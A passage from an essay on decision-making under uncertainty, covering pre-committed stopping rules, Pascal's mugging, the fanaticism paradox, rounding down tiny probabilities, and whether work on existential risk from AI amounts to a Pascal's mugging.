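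Ladish acknowledges the danger. He says that most extreme or violent plans are unlikely to work anyway, and that someone who has no outs should look for some rather than pretend to have them. He also separates convenient assumptions from things that have to go right for any plan to succeed. If survival requires both a technical solution and a political agreement, a researcher can sensibly work on the first while thinking the second unlikely. She assumes only that her work would be wasted without the agreement, not that the agreement will happen.

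Both sides have little evidence about what motivates people. Ladish mentioned a leading researcher whose motivation had suffered from Yudkowsky's talk of failure, but he didn't know how common this was. Another commenter expected that a hundred people playing to their own outs would often work at cross-purposes. They would still need to coordinate under a different slogan.

### Deciding in advance when to stop

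If commitment can't change how strongly a setback counts, the best time to decide how to interpret setbacks is before the work starts. In the opening example, suppose the group is now sure it can finish if it chooses to, and the plan has a 20% chance of being sound. The first stage has three milestones, and a sound plan has a 30% chance of missing each one, while an unsound plan has a 60% chance. After the first stage, the group has spent 5 and can't get it back. Finishing costs another 5, so it is worthwhile if the chance of success is above 5%, whereas starting was worthwhile for a group certain to finish only if that chance was above 10%.

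The right stopping point is different if failure does harm. The threshold for the plan in the second section that might end everything was 29%. Money already spent doesn't lower that threshold, because the danger comes from carrying the plan out.

| Milestones missed | Chance that the plan is sound | Finish the harmless plan? | Carry out the dangerous plan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | Yes | Yes |
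| One | 28% | Yes | No |
| Two | 10% | Yes | No |
| All three | 3% | No | No |

After two misses, the harmless plan's chance is just under 10%. The group is right to finish it, although it would be wrong to start a new plan with those odds, and it needs no special standard of evidence to justify continuing. It should give up only after a third miss. A sound plan would miss all three milestones less than 3% of the time. These figures assume that the milestones test different things. If one late delivery could make the group miss all three, three misses are much weaker evidence against the plan.

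Before starting, the group should write down these stopping conditions, its chance of finishing, its chance of success if it finishes, and every unlikely thing it is assuming. Between reviews, the members can then stop asking whether the plan will work and concentrate on the next milestone, which they can reach even if the plan later fails. Someone with no stake in the plan should judge whether they have reached each milestone, because she doesn't need to protect herself from despair. A funder could also withhold the second-stage money until the group has met at least one milestone, which would make the stopping condition hard to ignore.

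Some evidence will be of a kind nobody foresaw. If the group discovers that its plan could do serious harm, it should stop and reconsider without waiting for the next review. It should be slower to let unexpected good news override a stopping condition, since people who want to continue will be looking for reasons to do so. It could agree at the start that an outsider must approve any exception.

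## Should a tiny probability of an enormous gain decide what we do?

The group in the previous section needed a 5% chance of success to justify finishing its harmless plan. If success were worth a billion rather than 100, the same calculation would justify carrying on at odds of one in 200 million. Expected value sets no minimum probability. If there is no limit to how good an outcome can be, it ranks any sure good below some tiny probability of a sufficiently great one. This implication is called fanaticism.

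Bostrom illustrated the problem in 2009 with a story called "Pascal's Mugging". *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell, 2022) continues the story with the same numbers. A stranger in a dark alley asks the mathematician Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to use magic to give him 1,000 quadrillion (10<sup>18</sup>) days of happy life in return. Pascal thinks the chance that the stranger is honest is one in ten quadrillion (10<sup>−16</sup>). He values the wallet as much as one happy day, and he values every extra day equally. The offer is therefore worth 100 happy days on average, so he hands over the wallet.

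A lower probability wouldn't have protected Pascal, because the stranger could have promised more. Pascal would be safer if he always considered a promise ten times as large to be at least ten times less credible, because then raising the promise would never improve the offer. That is a sensible way to judge a stranger's promises, but the probabilities of other enormous outcomes may not fall as fast.

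Bostrom's argument about extinction also multiplies a very small number by a very large one. In his calculation from the first section, lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point saves 100 million lives on average. By this calculation, someone who had to choose between that reduction and the certain rescue of 99 million people should let the 99 million die, even though doing so would almost certainly achieve nothing.

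### Double or nothing at 51%

Tiny probabilities can also come from a series of bets that each have good odds. Suppose a gambler can stake all their money on a bet with a 51% chance of doubling it and a 49% chance of losing it all. Each round multiplies the expected value by 1.02 (0.51 × 2), so a gambler who maximises expected value accepts. After a win, they are offered the same bet and accept for the same reason.

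| Rounds | Prize if every round is won | Chance of having anything left | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times the stake | 51% | 1.02 |
| 10 | 1,024 times | 0.12% | 1.22 |
| 20 | about a million times | 1 in 700,000 | 1.49 |
| 100 | about 10<sup>30</sup> times | 6 in 10<sup>30</sup> | 7.2 |

After ten rounds, the expected value is 1.22 times the stake, but the gambler has a 99.88% chance of having lost everything. If the offers never stop, someone who always accepts is certain to lose everything eventually.

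A gambler betting money at such favourable odds does better to stake 2% of his wealth each time, which makes it grow slowly in the long run. A bet on humanity's survival may not be divisible in this way. But even the first round is a bad bet if a future twice as large is worth less than 1.96 times as much.

The second section's arguments against the objection that there is only one try may persuade someone to accept a single round, but they don't make the result of the whole series any easier to accept.

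### A choice between three unattractive views

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, build a similar chain of bets that are much harder to refuse. You are on your deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 99.9%, and nothing otherwise. Then he offers a hundred years at 99.8%, and so on. After $n$ trades, the ticket gives $10^n$ years with probability $0.999^n$.

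Each trade multiplies the reward by ten and lowers its probability by only a thousandth of its current value. After 50,000 trades, however, the chance of getting anything is less than one in 10<sup>21</sup>, and you will die that night. The argument can be set out in four steps:

1. Each ticket is better than the one before it.
2. If one ticket is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, then the first is better than the third. This principle is called transitivity.
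3. So the last ticket is better than the first.
4. The chain can be made as long as we like, so any sure good is worse than some tiny chance of a sufficiently great one.

Anyone who wants to avoid the conclusion has to reject the first step or the second. Beckstead and Thomas call a theory "timid" if it rejects the first step and "reckless" if it accepts the conclusion. "Reckless" means nearly the same as "fanatical". The argument doesn't rely on expected value, so giving up expected value isn't enough to escape it.

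Few people want to give up transitivity. Francis, in *Summary*, a plain-language account of the paper, finds it hard to see how the last deal could fail to beat the first if every deal improves on the one before. Giving it up also creates a practical problem. Someone who prefers each new ticket to the one before, but prefers the first ticket to the final one, would pay a small fee for every trade and another to get the first ticket back, leaving her with her original ticket and less money.

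### The costs of timidity

A timid theory implies that, at some point in the chain, no increase in the reward can make up for a slight fall in its probability. Beckstead and Thomas show that this leads to stranger results, though the implication itself may sound reasonable when the reward is already huge.

Suppose a machine has a 10% chance of being switched on, in which case it saves 1,000 people. An engineer can redesign it to save 10,000, but the new version has a 1% chance of malfunctioning and saving only 999. This looks like a clear improvement. A second redesign raises the 10,000 to 100,000 and lowers the 999 to 998. After a thousand such redesigns, the machine has a 9.9% chance of saving 10<sup>1003</sup> people and otherwise saves nobody. Anyone who thinks the original machine was at least as good as this one must say that at least one redesign was not an improvement, though each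 saves ten times as many people if the machine works and only one fewer if it malfunctions.

Timid theories also make our choices depend on events we can't affect. Suppose a theory says that a 50.1% chance of saving a million people is at least as good as a 50% chance of saving any larger number. Now consider two rescue plans in a world where people in a distant galaxy may save a million others, whatever we do:

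| | 50% of cases | 0.1% of cases | 49.9% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved in the distant galaxy | 1 million | 0 | 0 |
| Also saved by plan A | 0 | 1 million | 0 |
| Also saved by plan B | 1 trillion | 0 | 0 |

Plan B is 500 times as likely as plan A to succeed, and would save a million times as many people. But when we add the distant rescue, a million people are saved with a probability of 50.1% under plan A, and just over a trillion with a probability of 50% under plan B. The theory must therefore rank A at least as high as B. Without the distant rescue, it could rank B far above A.

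### The costs of fanaticism

Fanaticism has problems too, some of which involve logic as well as intuition. In the St Petersburg game, someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads. The prize is 2 units of value if that happens on the first flip, 4 on the second, 8 on the third, and so on. Each possible length of game adds 1 to the expected value (½ × 2, ¼ × 4, and so on), so the total is infinite.

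A maximiser of expected value would therefore prefer playing the game to any prize it can pay. If she has just won 1,024 units, she should give them up for a fresh game, which has a 75% chance of paying 4 or less. If two people each have a game to play, whoever plays first should want to swap their winnings, however large, for the other's unplayed game. Beckstead and Thomas prove that every fanatical theory allows gambles like this if it accepts that one gamble is at least as good as another whenever its outcome is certain to be at least as good.

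They also show that fanatics must prefer any chance of an infinite reward, however small, to every finite reward. If a fanatic prefers some tiny chance of a very long happy life to a certain finite reward, she should like the same chance of an endless happy life at least as much. Pascal's mugger could therefore offer her an endless happy life without working out how many days would be enough to persuade her.

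The rule of maximising expected value can fail to rank our options even when no reward is infinite. In *The unexpected value of the future*, Wilkinson discusses the Pasadena game, in which the prizes alternate between gains and losses so that their contributions to the expected value are 1, −½, ⅓, −¼ and so on. Adding these numbers in a different order can produce any total, so the game has no expected value. If there is any chance that the value of humanity's future follows such a pattern, none of our options has an expected value either, and the rule can't rank them. Wilkinson thinks a stronger version of the rule might solve this, but anyone who calculates expected lives saved in the ordinary way is assuming that the problem doesn't arise.

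### Wilkinson's case for accepting fanaticism

*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) argues that fanaticism is still the most plausible of the options. In its main example, a donor can spend $2,000 on bednets that are certain to prevent one death from malaria. She could instead fund research into running minds on positronium, an exotic form of matter that will be common in the far future. Her donation would have perhaps a one in 10<sup>100</sup> chance of leading to infinitely many blissful lives. Wilkinson admits that his own intuition favours the bednets.

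He gives little weight to that intuition because people are bad at thinking about small probabilities. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. In another, many people considered an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. These findings are a good reason to distrust a feeling that 1% is nothing, but a weaker reason to dismiss the judgement that one in 10<sup>100</sup> is too small to matter, since people can reach that judgement after doing the arithmetic.

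He also answers the philosopher Bradley Monton, who raises a version of the objection in the second section, that there is only one try. Wilkinson replies that many people make moral decisions, so fanatical choices would eventually succeed for some of them. At odds of one in 10<sup>100</sup>, this would take an enormous number of people. If eight billion people each made such a bet every second for a billion years, they would make fewer than 10<sup>27</sup> bets. Wilkinson suggests that the universe may well contain infinitely many decision-makers, but that is a large assumption to rely on when justifying a donation.

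Wilkinson's positive arguments are stronger. Suppose someone says that a one-in-a-million chance of saving any number of people is never better than saving 1,000 for certain. If she accepts that such a chance could be better than saving one person for certain, her preference reverses when we multiply the numbers of people by a thousand, although the odds and proportions stay the same. Wilkinson finds this absurd if every life adds the same amount of value.

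If she says no, and says the same about even smaller benefits, then a one-in-a-million chance of saving everyone is no better than the certainty of sparing one person a headache. There must then be two probabilities between one in a million and certainty, as close together as we like, such that no benefit at the lower one, however many lives it saves, is better than sparing someone a headache at the higher one.

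Wilkinson adds a version of the distant-galaxy problem. On some views that reject fanaticism, how we should choose today can depend on how well people lived in ancient Egypt, even though nothing we do can affect them. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, also concludes that no theory can fully satisfy our intuitions against fanaticism, because doing so would conflict with three principles: that preferences don't run in circles, that a gamble that is better in a certain minimal sense is preferable, and that any outcome could be better or worse. But he finds that a positive argument for even a weak form of fanaticism needs much more controversial assumptions.

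These arguments show that rejecting fanaticism has unwelcome implications, but not that they are worse than the implications of accepting it. People who give the St Petersburg problem a lot of weight can reasonably disagree with Wilkinson. *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* makes a more radical suggestion.

This 2024 blog post, a reply to Beckstead and Thomas, treats formal decision theory as a tool we can do without when it leads to paradox, as people did for most of history. That is a fair response to the devil's 50,000th ticket, but it is less helpful to a government deciding how much to spend on a one-in-a-million risk, because someone must still say where the theory stops working.

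### Rounding small probabilities down to zero

The simplest way to avoid fanaticism is to ignore any probability below some threshold, but proposed thresholds differ enormously. Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, reports that the Marquis de Condorcet suggested about one in 100,000, Borel one in a million, and Monton about one in two quadrillion. Monton derived his from his willingness to pay $50 for a St Petersburg game with prizes in dollars. Each of the first 50 flips adds a dollar to the game's expected value, so he must be ignoring any outcome that takes more than 50 flips.

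Ignoring probabilities below a threshold causes trouble wherever the threshold is set. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* gives the example of a drive to the shops with a 1 in 100,000 chance of an accident. The chance of an accident in any one inch of the journey is far smaller. If the driver considers each inch separately, she will ignore the risk in every one and leave her seatbelt off.

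Beckstead and Thomas suggest a repair, which they call tail discounting. It ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best and ignores both extremes, except to break ties, so it doesn't matter how finely one divides the journey. But it still has a sharp threshold, so saving one person with a probability just above it counts as better than saving 10<sup>80</sup> people with a probability just below it. With a threshold of 0.001%, a large enough reward at a probability of 0.0011% still beats any given sure good, though that bet is almost as unlikely to succeed as those the rule ignores.

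Rethink Priorities thinks rounding tiny probabilities down to zero is easier to defend when it reflects the limits of our evidence. We know the exact chance of 50 heads in a row, tiny as it is, but the chance that a mugger has magical powers is a guess. For the mugger, nobody has evidence that could distinguish one in a billion from one in two billion, just as a ruler marked only in centimetres can't show whether a board is 10.4 or 10.6 centimetres wide.

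Suppose one mugger offers a billion dollars for your wallet, and another, who would offer two billion, might be waiting around the corner. Whether to keep your wallet for the second depends on comparing two probabilities that you can't estimate. On this view, you may treat both as zero. The threshold for doing so is no longer arbitrary, because it depends on how precise the evidence is, but you still have to decide how much precision is enough.

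Rethink Priorities tests the idea of rounding tiny probabilities down to zero by imagining an asteroid that is about to destroy the Earth. You can buy a missile whose chance of stopping it is somewhere between zero and one in 900 million. Rounding down looks reckless, because wasting the price of a missile is far less serious than missing a chance to save everyone. Rethink Priorities proposes acting on a higher figure in the range when one possible mistake is so much worse than the other. Rounding down is more reasonable when the missile might also fall into terrorists' hands, or do harm in other ways that are about as likely as success.

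This is sensible advice, but it gives up much of the protection against fanaticism. If we may let the size of the stakes determine which probability we act on, a mugger can again get what he wants by raising the stakes. For plans whose value comes mostly from unlikely outcomes, it is still useful to check whether the probability rests on evidence or on ignorance, and to look for equally unlikely ways the plan could do harm.

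### Risk aversion and limits on value

Ordinary risk aversion doesn't prevent fanaticism. Suppose each tenfold increase in the number of people saved adds the same amount of utility. A one-in-a-million chance can still be better than saving a thousand people for certain, if the number it might save is about three million digits long. Buchak's theory, described in the fifth section, has the same weakness. If a cautious person squares the probabilities, a one-in-a-million chance needs a reward a trillion times as good as the sure thing, rather than a million times, but a devil with unlimited rewards can offer that too.

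A limit on value does work. If no outcome can be more than a million times as good as saving a certain city, then a chance of less than one in a million is never worth more than the city. The limit has to apply to value or utility as a whole, which produces odd choices even at ordinary odds. Beckstead and Thomas imagine two coin flips:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | 10<sup>10</sup> years of happy life | 1 hour of misery |
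| Option B | 10<sup>80</sup> years of happy life | 1 hour and 1 second of misery |

If ten billion years is very close to the limit, the extra years in option B are worth almost nothing, so the extra second of misery makes A better. A limit on how bad things can get is even harder to believe, since an extra year of suffering seems just as bad however many came before it.

Even with a limit on value, a long shot can still be the better choice. Beckstead and Thomas describe a utopia whose historians are almost certain that life has always been wonderful. A few conspiracy theorists claim that the records hide a terrible past. If the historians are right, the world's value is already close to the limit, and helping everyone now alive would add almost nothing to it. If the conspiracy theorists are right, the world's value is well below the limit, and helping people would add more. So an action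 that helps a few people only if the conspiracy theorists are right could be better than one that helps everyone if the historians are right.

### Planning for one's own mistakes

In Russell's sequel, a friend named Arnauld warns Pascal that he will probably meet more muggers and misjudge them. Pascal agrees to plan in advance for his errors. In their simplest example, half of all muggers have a 10<sup>−16</sup> chance of being honest and half have a 10<sup>−20</sup> chance, but Pascal can only guess which kind he has met. Each mugger promises just enough to give Pascal, by his own estimate, an expected return of 1.5 times the value of his wallet.

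Pascal's guesses carry no information about the true chance, so it averages about 5 × 10<sup>−17</sup> whatever he guesses. If he guesses the higher figure, the mugger's offer is really worth only 0.75 wallets, and Pascal should refuse. If he guesses the lower figure, the mugger has to promise 10,000 times as much, which makes the offer worth about 7,500 wallets. Pascal should therefore plan to refuse muggers who seem more honest and pay those who seem less honest.

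Russell's more realistic model leads to a similar plan. Someone who is as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low will overestimate small probabilities on average. If the true figure is 10<sup>−15</sup>, the average of 10<sup>−16</sup>, 10<sup>−15</sup> and 10<sup>−14</sup> is 3.7 times the true figure. Unusually high estimates should therefore be discounted, as with the optimizer's curse, and unusually low ones raised. But the discount is always finite, so a large enough promised gain will outweigh it. Allowing for error can change which speculative charity someone supports, but it doesn't remove fanaticism from the theory.

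### Is work on existential risk a Pascal's mugging?

Critics of AI safety sometimes call it a Pascal's mugging, and a common reply is that it can't be one because the risk of catastrophe is high. This reply confuses the probability of the catastrophe with the probability of preventing it. Suppose everyone knows that God will flip a coin at the end of time to send all of humanity to heaven or hell, and a stranger offers to fix the coin in exchange for your wallet. The chance of hell is 50%, but the chance that handing over your wallet changes the outcome is as tiny as in the original mugging.

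A better reply compares the work with voting. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one vote has a one-in-ten-million chance of deciding an election, and that the better government would be worth $500 to each of 100 million people. The vote is then worth $5,000 to the country on average, and few people would call the voter a fanatic. The comparison is imperfect because people also vote to keep democracy going, and votes can influence a government without changing who wins. But it shows that acting on a tiny chance of making the difference is not absurd in itself.

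Thorstad quotes a similar argument from the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill. Cycling 35 miles carries about a one-in-a-million risk of death, and nobody thinks it fanatical to wear a helmet. They put the chance that $1 billion of well-chosen spending would avert an existential catastrophe from AI at no less than 1 in 100,000. Dividing that chance equally among the dollars gives a rough idea of what smaller donors can expect:

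| | Probability |
|---|---|
| $1 billion averts a catastrophe | 1 in 100,000 |
| Risk of death from cycling 35 miles | 1 in a million |
| $1,000 averts a catastrophe | 1 in 100 billion |
| $1 averts a catastrophe | 1 in 100 trillion |
| Monton's threshold | 1 in 2 quadrillion |
| Pascal's mugger is honest | 1 in 10 quadrillion |

Monton's threshold would allow even a one-dollar donation and still rule out handing over Pascal's wallet. Borel's would rule out the $1,000 donation but not the $1 billion programme. It seems strange that a programme could be worth funding when none of the million donations that pay for it is worth making.

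The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell imagines a billion people who can each fire a missile at an asteroid that will otherwise kill everyone. Each missile has a one-in-a-billion chance of stopping it. If everyone fires, the chance that at least one missile hits is 63%. But if everyone ignores chances below one in 100 million, nobody fires and everyone dies. One solution is to judge the contributions together and ignore them only if their combined chance of success is below the threshold.

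Judging the victims' choices together doesn't strengthen the mugger's case, because their chances of benefiting aren't independent. Even if a billion people give him their wallets, the chance that anyone benefits is still tiny, because it all depends on whether he has magical powers. Most real projects fall between these cases. The first section's invented project clearly isn't a mugging, because its thousand contributors together lower the risk by one percentage point. But adding more contributors won't help if they all rely on a theory that has a one-in-a-trillion chance of being right.

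Yudkowsky is sometimes accused of relying on tiny probabilities, but he rejects arguments of that kind for working on existential risk. He thinks that if one project has only a tiny chance of affecting humanity's fate, there should be another with a larger chance and equally high stakes. He accepts that an extra dollar given to a large project raises its chance of success only very slightly. He considers the case for a project a Pascal's wager only if the project as a whole has a tiny chance of success and its supporters use the size of the prize to end the discussion.

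This is a good rule for choosing between plans to save humanity, but it gives no guidance when every such plan has only a tiny chance of success. Someone who took the bleak odds in his "Death with Dignity" post literally, and who could save a child from malaria instead, would have to decide whether fanaticism is true. She wouldn't have to decide that if the odds were one in a hundred, which is bleak but far from Pascalian.

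Work on AI also differs from voting because it may backfire. Many people in the field believe that some of their colleagues' projects increase the danger, though they disagree about which ones. If a donation has a 1 in 100 billion chance of averting a catastrophe and a 1 in 120 billion chance of causing one, its net benefit is only a sixth of what it would be without the risk of harm. A slight change in either estimate could make the donation harmful on balance. Joining a larger project doesn't remove this problem if the whole project might be a mistake.

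### Does a 1% chance need evidence?

Chappell and the philosopher David Thorstad disagree about the probabilities that go into these calculations. Many arguments for reducing existential risk assume a "time of perils", in which the risk is high now but will soon fall and stay low for a very long time. Thorstad argued that the evidence for this is inconclusive. Chappell replied that it doesn't need to be conclusive, because "even just a 1% chance of extremely high stakes" makes the stakes high on average.

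The assumption matters because it changes how much we gain by removing this century's risk. If the risk stays at 20% every century, humanity can expect to survive about four more centuries, and removing this century's risk would add only one. If the risk instead falls to 0.001% after this century, those who get through can expect about 100,000 more centuries. Removing this century's 20% risk would then add about 20,000 centuries on average.

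| Probability of a time of perils | Expected gain from it, in centuries |
|---|---|
| 100% | 20,000 |
| 1% | 200 |
| 0.005% | 1 |
| 0.00001% | 0.002 |

If the time of perils hypothesis has a 1% probability of being true, it accounts for nearly all the value of reducing the risk. Chappell is therefore right that showing a hypothesis to be improbable doesn't show that it can be ignored. But if the probability of the time of perils is below about 0.005%, it contributes less value than the single century we would gain anyway.

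Thorstad objects to assigning the 1% without new evidence, a habit he calls the "nontrivial probability gambit". Anyone can invent scenarios with enormous stakes, such as his "time of carols", in which everyone in the future is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas songs forever. He would give this a probability below 10<sup>−100</sup>. Most detailed claims about the distant future must be very improbable, because so many are incompatible with one another.

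The time of perils is such a claim, at least in the versions that produce the largest numbers. These versions require existential risk to be as high as 10–20% this century, to fall by a factor of 10,000 to 100,000 within a few centuries, and then to stay low without exception for a million or even a billion years. Thorstad thinks it far from obvious that all of this together deserves a probability near 1%.

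He also points out that each use of the gambit lowers the expected value further. An advocate may need one generous probability for the time of perils, another for an enormous future population, and others for disputed moral theories. If each is 1% and they are independent, every use divides the expected value by a hundred. Starting from Greaves and MacAskill's 1 in 100,000, six uses bring the probability down to 10<sup>−17</sup>, below even Monton's threshold. Some estimates would still be large after such reductions. Thorstad quotes the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, who gives a 0.01% chance to a future of 10<sup>52</sup> happy people and still finds that lowering extinction risk by one part in 10<sup>20</sup> would save an expected 10<sup>28</sup> lives. But an estimate that stays large after so many reductions depends almost entirely on the 10<sup>52</sup> figure and on accepting fanaticism.

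Chappell replied in the comments that Thorstad had misread him. He had meant his numbers as illustrations for people who already find the time of perils credible, and wasn't trying to persuade anyone who considers its probability negligible. He objected that Thorstad's earlier paper treated "inconclusive" as grounds for dismissing the hypothesis. He had also made an exception for cases where an opposite scenario cancels the first, and he doesn't find the time of carols remotely as credible as the time of perils.

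Another commenter thought the real disagreement was about whether the time of perils deserves a very low probability, and was inclined to side with Chappell if "very low" meant less than 1 in 10,000. At that probability, the time of perils would still add two centuries in the example above, twice the gain without it. The two philosophers could agree on how expected value works and still reach opposite conclusions if one put the probability nearer to one in a hundred and the other nearer to one in a million. Either figure needs an argument based on what we know about why existential risk might fall and whether it would stay low, because the size of the stakes doesn't determine the probability.
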